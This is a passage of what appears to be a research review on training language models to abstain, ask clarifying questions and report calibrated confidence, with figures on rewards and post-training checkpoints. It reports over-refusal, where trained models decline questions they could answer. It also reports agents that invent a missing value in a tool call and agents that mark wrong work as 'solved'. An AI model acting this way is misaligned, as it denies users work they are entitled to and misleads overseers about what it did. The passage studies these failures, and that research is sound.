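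The gains are also less clear than the table suggests. Before training, Qwen with an "I don't know" option was right 65% of the time and wrong 27%, better than after training at r = 0. Only the highest reward clearly reduced its errors. The trained models' test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

On open-ended maths, the same method with r = −0.25 had no effect on abstention, because Granite said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its responses before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reinforce. A round of SFT in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know" fixed this. With r = −0.5, wrong answers then fell from 54% to 26% and right ones from 46% to 35%.

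### Collapse into silence

Granite's refusal to answer anything is an extreme case of over-refusal, or declining questions the model could have answered. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced over-refusal in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia, with a penalty for errors large enough that answering everything would lose points. On 500 questions the model could reliably answer correctly, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

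The hard questions caused the collapse. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, the probability of answering the easy ones stayed at 100%. With that signal included, the model learned a general tendency to decline before it learned which questions to decline. The KL penalty didn't help. If a is the probability of answering, the reward and the KL penalty both act on its log-odds with a strength proportional to a(1 − a), so both effects fade as a approaches zero. A 7B model collapsed just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

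Standard GRPO can cancel the effect of a larger penalty because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight answers and the other seven decline. The one answer gets a training signal of about +2.6 if it is right and −2.6 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9, so the confidence threshold for answering reverts to 50%.

Whether a model collapses seems to depend on the penalty relative to its average accuracy. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 1.5B model that got 70% of its grade-school maths answers right. By their formula, a model with accuracy p should stop answering when the penalty exceeds p/(1 − p), which is about 2.3 here. In practice it kept answering at a penalty of about 3 and almost entirely stopped at about 9. They explain that the model improved during training, and answering is worthwhile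 at a penalty of 3 once accuracy passes 75%. This suggests starting with a mild penalty and raising it later. Such a schedule worked in their experiments on logic puzzles, but they didn't test it on abstention.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes another safeguard for search agents. The reward for declining falls when the model declines more often than its ability warrants and rises when it declines too rarely. Che and colleagues instead propose removing the option to decline from training. Their model always answers and reports its confidence, and the developer applies a threshold afterwards, much as with RLCR. On the same kind of mixture, this method raised the share of questions above the threshold from 47% to about 80% and improved the Brier score from 0.27 to 0.22.

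Unsafe confidence rewards can cause the same collapse. Under two of the rewards Tan and colleagues tested, Qwen3-4B's abstention rate on hard maths rose from 3% to about 99%. To prevent this, Che and colleagues advise giving correctness more weight than the Brier term.

A threshold applied afterwards is also easier to adjust for the stakes. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), earlier attempts to train one model to follow any threshold or penalty given in the prompt had weak effects, although models trained for a single high penalty did well.

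### Naming the missing information

"I don't know" by itself doesn't help a user fix an incomplete question. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to say what is missing as well. The model first went through SFT on 4,600 worked examples from several subjects, and then GRPO on the maths data from Shi and colleagues, with about 30% unanswerable problems. Apart from a point for correct format, the rewards were:

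| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or unfounded answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with the right gap named | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" without it | −1 | 0.3 |

A separate 3B model judged whether the explanation matched a reference. On the researchers' own test, which covers several subjects, the trained model declined 68% of unanswerable questions, up from 9%, and named the right gap in 55% of them, up from under 1%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, declined 52% and named the gap in 47%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 49% to 57%, while needless refusals rose from 19% to 20%.

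Liang and colleagues conclude that the method preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true relative to the starting model. But the same training without unanswerable questions reached 67.5% accuracy with 0.5% needless refusals, so learning to decline reduced the possible gain in accuracy by about ten points.

The −1 penalty for needless refusals limited that downside. Without it, the model declined 82% of unanswerable questions but also 36% of answerable ones. But the penalty also means that on an answerable question, even a guess that is almost certainly wrong scores better than "I don't know". The reward therefore teaches the model to recognize unanswerable questions, but gives it no incentive to admit when it doesn't know the answer to an answerable one.

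Simpler methods achieved much of the gain. SFT alone raised the rate of correctly named gaps to 37%, and five examples in the prompt, without any training, raised it to 44%.

### Stopping once the gap is found

Reasoning models often notice that information is missing and then answer anyway. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify the gap. They spent the rest on repeated attempts, sometimes with an invented figure in place of the missing one. The proposed remedy is a reward that penalises reasoning past that point:

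reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here accuracy is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that another language model judges to identify missing information. If two responses correctly abstain and each first identifies the missing information in sentence 5, the one with 10 sentences of reasoning receives a reward of 0.75 and the one with 50 receives 0.55.

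Across three 4B models and one 8B model, this reward improved abstention by about 15 points on average and shortened reasoning by 44%, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about three points. A plain length penalty lowered accuracy by about nine points. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that their reward reduces accuracy less because it reinforces a stopping point already present in the model's reasoning, whereas the plain penalty forces all reasoning into a narrow range of lengths.

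However, rewarding accuracy alone, with correct abstentions counted as accurate, also improved abstention, with a loss of only two points. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from rewarding abstention, and the clearest benefit of the extra term is shorter reasoning. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) likewise found that plain reinforcement learning on questions with missing premises shortened responses and slightly improved success on hard maths.

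### From maths to other subjects

Shi and colleagues report that training on unsolvable maths problems also taught a model to decline unanswerable factual questions. After training with 10% unsolvable problems, Qwen2.5-7B declined 94% of questions such as where all aliens are located, compared with 1% after ordinary training. The test, SelfAware, included no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. SelfAware is also easy for some models. Abstain-R1's starting model already declined 82% of its questions, but only 9% of the unanswerable questions in Liang and colleagues' own test.

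Abstain-R1's results are less encouraging. On Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice benchmark absent from its training, it declined 40% of unanswerable questions, up from 30%, while needless refusals rose from 15% to 17%. This improvement isn't purely transfer from maths, since the SFT examples covered medicine, world knowledge and other subjects. Some of the habit of declining seems to carry over, but there is little good evidence that it stays selective on unfamiliar topics.

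### Training models to ask

An agent that is missing a detail should usually ask the user for it. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this with a method called CIGAsk. The training questions were about financial tables and sometimes left out a detail such as the year. The model gains 0.3 for asking for clarification when a question is ambiguous, and loses 0.3 for not asking when it is ambiguous or for asking when it is clear. It also receives a reward for useful clarifying questions, based on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a frozen model assigns to the correct answer. If the reply raises that probability from 20% to 60%, this reward is 0.3 × log 3, or about 0.33.

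After SFT on example dialogues, the model never asked for clarification. After reinforcement learning, it asked for clarification on about 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones, and its answer score (word overlap with the correct answer) rose from 0.58 to 0.80. Because only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, roughly three in five of the model's requests would be unnecessary at these rates.

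Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) report the best result on coding in *Asking What Matters*. They removed information from real bug reports and trained an 8B model, CLARITI, to question a simulated user before a separate agent attempted the repair. They rewarded it for asking questions that were specific to the bug, answerable by the user, not already answered in the report, and aimed at the kinds of detail most closely linked to successful repairs.

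| Source of questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per bug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI after SFT only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Complete bug report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI repaired only three more of the 250 bugs than GPT-5 did, so its main advantage is that it asked 41% fewer questions. When it was trained without the reward for answerable questions, its success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than not asking. Every bug report in the test was missing information, so the experiment didn't measure how often CLARITI would interrupt a user whose report was complete.

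Tool use shows most clearly that noticing missing information and asking for it are separate skills. In *StateAlign*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B tasks that lacked a required value. In one task, the model ended its reasoning by deciding to ask for the user's phone number, but then called the tool with an invented one. Overall, it noticed the missing value in 95% of cases, but correctly asked for it in only 69% of those.

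Lu and colleagues pair each such task with a version that includes the missing value. Calling the tool too early gets no reward, and a frozen copy of the starting model scores each word of the response by how much better it fits the actual task than the paired version. The rate at which the model correctly asked for the missing value rose to 83%. It still chose the right tool 97% of the time when the value was present, so it hadn't become hesitant in general. Training helped less when no tool was available. The starting model hallucinated tool use in 60% of those cases, and their method reduced this only to 56%. Training on the same tasks with the outcome reward alone raised it to 62%.

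## Controlled experiments: training agents that act over many steps

An agent that tidies a Downloads folder may take thirty steps. If each step independently had a 98% chance of being right, all thirty would be right only 55% of the time. Real errors are not independent, though, because one early misjudgement can affect many later steps.

According to *LProp* (2026), when one step passes on its result without its uncertainty, later steps treat a tentative judgement as a reliable premise. For example, if an agent thinks a file is "probably an old draft" but records it as "old draft" in its notes, a later step may delete the file. To stay calibrated, the agent has to keep track of its uncertainty and revise it as tool results arrive. Those results vary in quality. A program's error message is hard to misread, but a web page may be out of date or irrelevant.

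The reward usually comes only at the end, and GRPO gives every step of an attempt roughly the same credit. Training therefore reinforces the agent's decision at step 4 to delete something without reading it if the attempt passes the final check, and discourages even the careful steps if the attempt fails. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) identifies this mismatch in search agents, and *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) notes that a wrong early tool call may become visible only many turns later. Over enough attempts, training should still favor the good steps, but only if the bad ones lower the final reward.

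### Search and code affect confidence differently

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One answered without tools, one was instructed to use a tool, and one was trained to use it with reinforcement learning. The search tool simulated web search using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the code tool ran Python programs. Each cell gives accuracy, then average stated confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong.

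| Test | No tool | Instructed to use tool | Trained to use tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions (search) | 15.5%, 87.9% | 34.3%, 90.1% | 43.1%, 94.8% |
| HotpotQA (search) | 18.7%, 85.9% | 22.4%, 91.1% | 27.4%, 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 12.2%, 96.8% | 4.4%, 91.5% | 18.2%, 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 15.7%, 96.8% | 5.8%, 90.4% | 19.8%, 87.9% |
| MATH-500 (code) | 63.4%, 97.1% | 48.6%, 91.3% | 77.0%, 89.0% |

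The trained agent with search was 7 to 11 points more confident in its wrong answers than the model without tools, while the trained agent with code was 8 to 10 points less confident. Xuan and colleagues think this is because a faulty program often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns some text, which the agent mistakes for evidence that its answer is right.

That explanation is plausible, but the subject matter could account for some of the difference, because the search tests were all trivia and the code tests were all maths. Confidence in wrong answers is also only part of calibration. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose by 28 points, so the overall gap between confidence and accuracy probably shrank, from about 0.7 to 0.53. On HotpotQA, the gap stayed at about 0.7. The agent that ran code was still almost 90% confident when it was wrong.

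### Rewarding a search agent for honest confidence

Xuan and colleagues then trained three Qwen search agents to state their confidence, using GRPO on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. They tried the RLCR reward, the same reward with the Brier term cut to a third, and a new one that they call the margin-separated reward. With q as the stated confidence, the new reward is:

right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)

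wrong answer: −β₂q²

A right answer therefore earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. If the chance of being right is p, the best confidence to report is β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p)), which equals p only when β₁ and β₂ are equal. In that case, the new reward just weights correctness against the Brier term differently. At β = 0.5, for example, it is exactly 1.5 times the one-third version.

The table gives accuracy and ECE on a verified subset of SimpleQA, which was not in the training data.

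| Model | Correctness only | Full Brier term | One-third Brier term | Margin-separated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8%, 0.610 | 21.2%, 0.027 | 35.8%, 0.203 | 36.6%, 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7%, 0.441 | 24.4%, 0.050 | 40.5%, 0.177 | 40.9%, 0.150 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.2%, 0.287 | 33.1%, 0.036 | 40.1%, 0.127 | 41.8%, 0.106 |

The full Brier term gave by far the lowest ECE, but partly by making the agents give up. On Natural Questions, the 3B agent's accuracy fell from 43% to 22%, with an ECE and a Brier score of 0.091 and an AUROC of 0.941. An agent would get these scores if it claimed 100% confidence on 31 of every 100 questions, answered about 22 of those correctly, and gave wrong answers with zero confidence to the other 69. Under this reward, even an honest agent earns little on hard questions (0.04 on average at a 20% chance of success), so it has little incentive to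 keep trying. The other two rewards preserved accuracy and gave similar results, as expected from the algebra.

The better calibration carried over to unfamiliar questions, as the table shows. Xuan and colleagues also report that it carried over from the Wikipedia copy to live web search, where accuracy was within one percentage point of the ordinary agents'. But live search raised accuracy to between 70% and 85%, so there was less overconfidence to correct. Even an agent that always claimed certainty would have an ECE of only 0.15 to 0.30.

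The maths results come from a separate agent trained with the code tool, so they show that the method works with another tool, but not that calibration transfers between tools. This agent's ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but was still above 0.5 on the two harder AIME sets.

### Judging success from the environment's feedback

An agent often sees evidence of its own success or failure before it finishes. *Closing the Reflection Gap* (Zhu, 2026) studies this with agents that write SQL database queries. The database runs the query and returns data or an error message. The agent then gives a verdict of "solved" or "not solved". In the multi-turn version, the agent has up to six turns, and its last verdict counts.

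The starting agents were overconfident, but they also doubted some of their correct answers. Of the answers that a 7B Qwen2.5-Coder agent marked as not solved, 54% were right. Reinforcement learning for correct answers lowered that figure only to 44%. Zhu attributes this to training discouraging everything in a failed attempt, including an honest admission of failure, and reinforcing everything in a successful one, including needless doubt. However, training would discourage a false claim of success in the same failed attempt just as strongly, so these effects should roughly cancel. The outcome reward may instead leave the agent's verdict on its own answer untrained.

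Zhu's method, RefGRPO, adds a bonus for a correct verdict:

reward = r + α × c

Here r is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, and c is 1 if the verdict matches. At α = 0.1, the agent earns 0.1 for a failure it admits and 0 for one it presents as a success. α stays at 0.1 for the first two-thirds of training, then drops to 0 to focus the last third of training on the task.

The weight α changes because a permanent bonus can reduce accuracy. In the multi-turn version with a 3B agent, accuracy was 72.5% both without the bonus and with α fixed at 0.1, 71.5% with α fixed at 0.2, and 72.9% with the changing weight. In the single-turn version, even a fixed α of 0.1 lowered accuracy slightly. Zhu attributes the loss to part of the training signal going to the verdict instead of the answer. GRPO's scaling may make this worse. When all attempts at a question succeed or all fail, their rewards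 differ only because of the verdicts, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even a small bonus into a full-strength signal.

These are the multi-turn results for the 7B agent:

| Version | Accuracy | "Solved" but wrong | "Not solved" but right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 68.7% | 25.0% | 54.3% |
| Correctness reward only | 75.1% | 22.8% | 44.4% |
| RefGRPO | 76.5% | 22.4% | 7.7% |

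The last column shows a large improvement, but the figures also imply that the RefGRPO agent marked only 1% or 2% of its answers as not solved, compared with about 6% after ordinary training. Those few marks were usually correct, but nearly a quarter of all its answers were wrong, so a user who relied on "solved" was hardly any safer. In the single-turn version, a 3B agent's admissions of failure were almost always right but covered at most 30% of its errors. The errors it admitted may have been mostly obvious ones, such as queries that produced an error message.

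*Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has the agent predict whether its action will succeed before it gets any feedback, then gives double weight in training to attempts where the prediction was wrong. On science questions, 24% of the successes the agent predicted were actually failures at the end of training, compared with 34% under the ordinary method and 33% when the extra weight was assigned at random. On a tool-use test, the share was 34%, compared with 41% under the ordinary method and 36% with random weighting, so using the predictions to assign the weight improved less on random weighting there.

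Overconfident failures were the main problem on these single-turn tasks, but underconfident successes were more common on a multi-turn task for a personal agent. Together with Zhu's results, this is a reason not to assume that every agent needs to be made less confident.

### Predicting failure before the task ends

A confidence estimate given only at the end of a task comes too late to prevent damage. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state at every step how likely it was to succeed at the whole task. He used ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (simulated online shopping). The main reward was a Brier term that compared the confidence stated at each step with the attempt's outcome.

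Hathidara first trained on recorded attempts and compared six forms of the reward on WebShop: Brier, logarithmic, spherical (another rule that favours honesty), absolute error, a ranking reward, and one based on choosing between proceeding and abstaining. All six reached an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88, with overlapping error margins, compared with 0.56 for the task reward alone. This comparison covers only ranking. Because the absolute-error reward favours stating 0% or 100%, a model trained with it could rank steps as well as one trained with the Brier reward and still be badly calibrated.

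The choice of training algorithm made more difference. With the same reward, GRPO reached 0.61 and 0.68 in two runs, while RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others, reached 0.80 and 0.88. PPO scored 0.50, which is chance, in every run. Its learned estimate of the expected reward started untrained and produced large, noisy training signals for roughly the first 15 updates. The model's output collapsed, and it never learned to write its confidence in a readable form. The scoring program counted each missing value as 50%, so every attempt received the same reward and the model could not learn from the differences. GRPO and RLOO avoided the collapse because they compare attempts directly, without a learned estimate.

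Stated confidence can also collapse toward 0% or 100%. To prevent this, Hathidara added a small bonus proportional to 4c(1 − c), where c is the stated confidence, which is largest at 50%. On WebShop, AUROC fell from 0.75 without the bonus to 0.58 with a bonus weight of 0.15. Most confidences there had not collapsed even without the bonus, since 64% were between 20% and 80%.

Hathidara then trained agents through live interaction with ALFWorld, using four versions of the reward. ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, mostly because the agents learned that they usually fail. Their average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 5.7% of steps came from successful attempts. An agent that stated 5.7% confidence at every step would get a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored 0.044 to 0.054.

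The agent also became somewhat better at predicting whether it would succeed. Over the first three training steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, with no loss of task success. The gain came from recognising which tasks were hard. When the agent attempted the same ALFWorld task several times, training did not detectably help it predict which attempts would succeed. In TextWorld this ability improved in the first few steps, but a control run did not establish that the confidence reward was the cause. Such an agent might warn a user that a folder is difficult to sort, but would be less likely to notice that a particular attempt is about to delete the wrong file.

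An agent's step count can predict the outcome of a task as well as its stated confidence, or better. Failed attempts tend to take more steps, and in ALFWorld the step count predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.82, against 0.74 for the untrained agent's confidence. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat the step count. Pooling all stages of a task also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the late stages. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead leaves the agent unchanged and trains a separate predictor on features of the whole run.

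### Greedy choices, and knowing without doing

An agent can also have the right information and still choose badly. *LLMs Are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) examined this with Google's Gemma 2 models in a simple game. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can from several coloured buttons, each of which gives random rewards with a different average. To do well, it must try the buttons before it settles on one.

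All the models were greedy, meaning they settled early on the best button they had tried. With ten buttons, the 2B model tried 40% of them on average, and the 9B and 27B models tried 65%. The 2B model also had a frequency bias. When the researchers gave it a history with one button repeated many times, it picked that button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27B model did so 14% of the time.

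To separate errors in calculation from errors in action, Schmied and colleagues asked the 27B model to calculate which button to press using a standard algorithm, which adds a bonus to a button's average payoff if the model has rarely tried it. The model calculated the right button almost nine times in ten. But on 58% of all presses, it calculated correctly and then pressed the greedy choice, the best-scoring button among those already tried. It calculated correctly and pressed the right button on only 22% of presses.

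Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models with reinforcement learning on reasoning that the models wrote themselves, using the game's payoffs as the reward. Both models earned higher payoffs after training. The share of buttons that the 2B model tried fell at first, then rose, and ended 12 percentage points higher. When the history contained few repetitions, the share of choices that followed the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%, but the bias toward that button remained strong after many repetitions. The researchers conclude that training also narrows the gap between knowing and doing. Their evidence for this is mostly indirect, because their figures for the gap come from the 27B model, which they did not train.

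Reward maximisation did more than sharpen the model's first preference here, because trying more buttons early earns more reward over 50 presses. Giving the model a point for pressing each untried button further raised the share tried, from about 50% to 70%. Supervised fine-tuning on records of the standard algorithm worked even better and roughly matched the algorithm.

An agent can explore more without being more cautious. Trying an untested button takes one press, but deleting an unread spreadsheet may erase the user's budget. The finding that a model can work out the right action and then take a different one is more relevant to caution.

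### From confidence to action

Other studies have found the same gap between what models state and what they do. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models often describe their uncertainty accurately but fail to act on it, even under severe penalties for error. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), fabricated evidence made models 48 percentage points more likely to commit to a prediction, although their stated probabilities moved only about 3 points further from 50%. The best single cutoff on those stated probabilities would have separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 84% accuracy, compared with 68% for the models' own decisions. The researchers chose that cutoff with hindsight, so the real gap is probably smaller. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) attributes some failures in simple grid worlds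 to how agents turn information into action, not to missing information.

These results complicate the earlier finding that confidence drives Gemma's decision to abstain on multiple-choice questions. They also mean that training an agent to state its confidence accurately may not change its actions. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), calibration training cut a search agent's Brier score from 0.43 to 0.21 in one setting, but accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 53.0%. The task made no use of the agent's stated confidence. Accuracy improved much more when a second agent received that confidence and could search further or revise the answer.

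The harness can also act on confidence. In *ReDAct* (2026), it passes a decision from a small model to a larger one when the small model's uncertainty is high, which matters most where a single wrong step can ruin the task. Training can also reduce needless actions. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) penalised redundant tool calls, mainly on easy questions, and cut tool calls by 18% to 25% while improving performance. Their aim was efficiency, though, and a redundant search does far less harm than a mistaken deletion.

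None of these studies runs the direct experiment, which would be to train one copy of an agent with a calibration reward and another without, give both tools that can do lasting damage, and compare how much damage each does. Most of the trained agents have between 2 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, and they answer trivia, query databases or play text games in which a mistake only lowers the score. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) does address safety, but it prompts agents, rather than training them, to quit when they cannot rule out harm from any available action.

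The closest test of whether confidence can be used to prevent harm is in *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, 2026). They passed harmful outputs from several models through a filter that could block an action before it took effect. A filter based only on calibrated confidence reduced harmful actions slightly. Adding checks on things like citations, outdated information and safety rules cut them to between 10% and 13% of the original number. But the "actions" were answers to medical, financial and general-knowledge questions, and a false answer to a general-knowledge question counted as harm. The models also had no calibration training, so the result doesn't show how a better-calibrated agent would behave with a user's files.

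## Released checkpoints: behaviour measured after each stage of an open recipe

The controlled experiments changed one training step at a time, mostly on models that had already been through post-training. With released checkpoints, a researcher can instead give the same test to the successive pretrained, SFT, DPO and RLVR versions of one model family. This requires no training, and it covers the full-sized steps that developers use, including the first one, from the pretrained model to SFT.

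The disadvantage is that each stage changes both the data and the method. If a model becomes more confident after DPO, the cause could be DPO itself or the answers that the developers marked as better. To tell these apart, someone has to rerun the stage with only one of them changed.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) showed that the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and that the match was worse after post-training. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, identify this as the first sign that preference training can worsen calibration. But OpenAI released neither the pretrained model nor any intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders couldn't check whether SFT or RLHF had caused the change, or whether it extended to other kinds of confidence. Open recipes let them investigate both questions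 in smaller models.

### Confidence after each stage

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 7B on TriviaQA after each stage. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the Allen Institute's Llama 3.1 8B checkpoints from the Tülu 3 stages on four-option medical exam questions. The table gives the ECE.

| Model and kind of confidence | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
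| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2, token probability | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| OLMo 2, stated | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| OLMo 2, agreement between samples | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |
| Tülu 3, probability of the chosen option | 0.149 | 0.251 | 0.252 |

DPO made token probabilities less well calibrated in both families. RLVR made them slightly worse still in OLMo 2 and left them about the same in Tülu 3. The pretrained OLMo 2 was better calibrated than any of its later versions. For Tülu 3, the nearest available comparison is Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of its pretrained model. Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 0.095 on the medical questions.

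The other two kinds of confidence improved with each stage. The BaseCal paper concludes that all these post-training methods impair calibration, but its figures support this only for token probabilities. Stated confidence was by far the worst of the three measures after SFT, but slightly better than token probability after RLVR. Tan and colleagues attribute this uneven performance to the fact that stated confidence depends on how well the model follows instructions, which later stages improve. Higher accuracy could also explain part of the gain.

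Much of the damage to token probabilities seems to be a change of scale. Luo and colleagues (2025) divided each model's raw scores by a single number, called a temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes every prediction less extreme without changing which answer ranks first. They chose the temperature that brought the post-trained model's confidence closest to the pretrained model's, using only questions on which both models gave the same answer, so they needed no answer key. This lowered the ECE to between 0.046 and 0.060 at all three Tülu 3 stages. The Brier scores fell to about 0.21 at every stage, from 0.24 after SFT and 0.28 after DPO and RLVR. DPO had therefore made the model's confidence more extreme without making it noticeably less informative.

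A follow-up study, *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compared the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B with Meta's finished assistant, layer by layer, on general-knowledge questions. When the two models chose different answers, their predictions diverged sharply at some intermediate layer. When they chose the same answer, their predictions stayed similar through most of the network, but the assistant ended up more confident. Better knowledge can't justify that extra confidence, because the two models are equally accurate on the questions they answer identically.

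BaseCal also shows that the information needed for calibration remains after post-training. Its simplest method uses the pretrained model to score the finished assistant's answers. For OLMo 2 on TriviaQA, this cut the ECE from 0.212 to 0.027. A version that uses less compute, which maps the assistant's last internal state to the pretrained model's, reached 0.031. The pretrained model's scores were less reliable on three other sets of open-ended questions, with an ECE of 0.16 to 0.23, compared with 0.36 to 0.45 for the assistant's own scores.

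### Confident errors

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted how often models were wrong while almost certain, which an average calibration error doesn't show. They put 22,267 trivia questions to each stage of Tülu 3 8B and of Zephyr, a chat model made from Mistral 7B with SFT and DPO. They counted a model as almost certain if the geometric mean of its answer's token probabilities was at least 0.95. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

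| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 3: pretrained | 6.5% | 0.28% (63 answers) | 4% |
| Tülu 3: SFT | 13.3% | 1.16% (258) | 8% |
| Tülu 3: DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% (621) | 12% |
| Tülu 3: RLVR | 24.6% | 3.83% (852) | 13% |
| Zephyr: pretrained | 13.0% | 0.84% (186) | 6% |
| Zephyr: SFT | 0.4% | 0.06% (13) | 14% |
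| Zephyr: DPO | 15.0% | 2.99% (655) | 17% |

In Tülu 3, the number of confident errors increased at every stage and ended at almost 14 times its original level, while confident correct answers increased less than fourfold. SFT quadrupled the errors, and DPO added the largest number. RLVR added another 231, a clearer effect than it had on the medical questions.

Zephyr's count of confident errors fell to 13 after SFT and then rose to 655. Huang and colleagues attribute the dip to the SFT model's short answers, in which ordinary variation in words such as "The" and "official" pulled the average probability below the 0.95 cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.80, the SFT model made 1,473 confident errors, slightly more than the pretrained model's 1,341.

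Length also makes the rest of Zephyr's figures hard to interpret. At the 0.95 cut-off, a three-token answer has a total probability of 0.86, while a 30-token answer, typical of Zephyr after DPO, has a total probability of 0.21. Huang and colleagues also measure the spread of probabilities over the first token, which doesn't depend on answer length. This spread narrowed at every stage in both families, but the first token of a full sentence may only be the start of a stock phrase. Tülu 3's results are easier to trust because its answers stayed at about three tokens throughout.

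Even those figures are approximate. For the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B model, the paper reports 63 confident errors in this comparison, 38 in its main results and 23 in total when broken down by dataset. Its tables are also inconsistent about whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy.

The prompt format matters too, because a pretrained model has no chat format. In a separate test of three finished assistants, Huang and colleagues replaced the chat format with a bare question. Confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral 7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3 8B and from 637 to 108 for Llama 3 8B. The pretrained versions made 63, 92 and 18 such errors. The researchers conclude that changes in the weights account for most of the increase from pretrained model to assistant, but by these counts, the chat format accounts for 49% of it in Mistral, 66% in Qwen3 and 85% in Llama 3. In Tülu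 3, this problem most affects the comparison between the pretrained model and the SFT checkpoint, because all checkpoints from SFT onwards use the same chat format.

The researchers also ran DPO themselves, which gives better evidence about its effect. Starting from a Mistral 7B assistant with 1,615 confident errors, one pass over the preference data left 1,630. After eight passes there were 2,409, and accuracy had dropped from 47.6% to 43.8%. They then changed the DPO loss so that widening the gap between the better and the worse answer stops paying off at a ceiling M:

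loss = −log σ( min(βΔ, M) ), with M = 3.8 × exp(−H / log V)

Here Δ is the change in the log-odds of the better answer over the worse one, H is the entropy of the starting model's prediction and V is the size of its vocabulary. The ceiling is lower when the starting model was less sure. After eight passes with this loss, the model made 1,559 confident errors, and accuracy was still 47.6%. DPO's objective can produce confident errors, as the theory predicts, but the damage depends on how far training goes. Qwen3 8B showed no such growth in confident errors under ordinary DPO.

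### Why SFT helps in some studies and hurts in others

The Tülu 3 results seem to contradict the controlled experiments by Xie and colleagues and by Yaldiz and colleagues, in which SFT sharply lowered the ECE. After SFT, Tülu 3 had an ECE of 0.149 and four times as many confident errors as its pretrained model. Xiao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning lowered the ECE. They fine-tuned several preference-trained models on questions with labelled answers, and the ECE fell from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07.

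A difference in how the researchers measured confidence can't explain this, because Tülu 3's 0.149 comes from the probability of the chosen option in a multiple-choice question, the same measure that Yaldiz and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues used. The choice of measure matters more for the later stages, where the calibration of OLMo 2's token probabilities got worse while that of its stated confidence got better.

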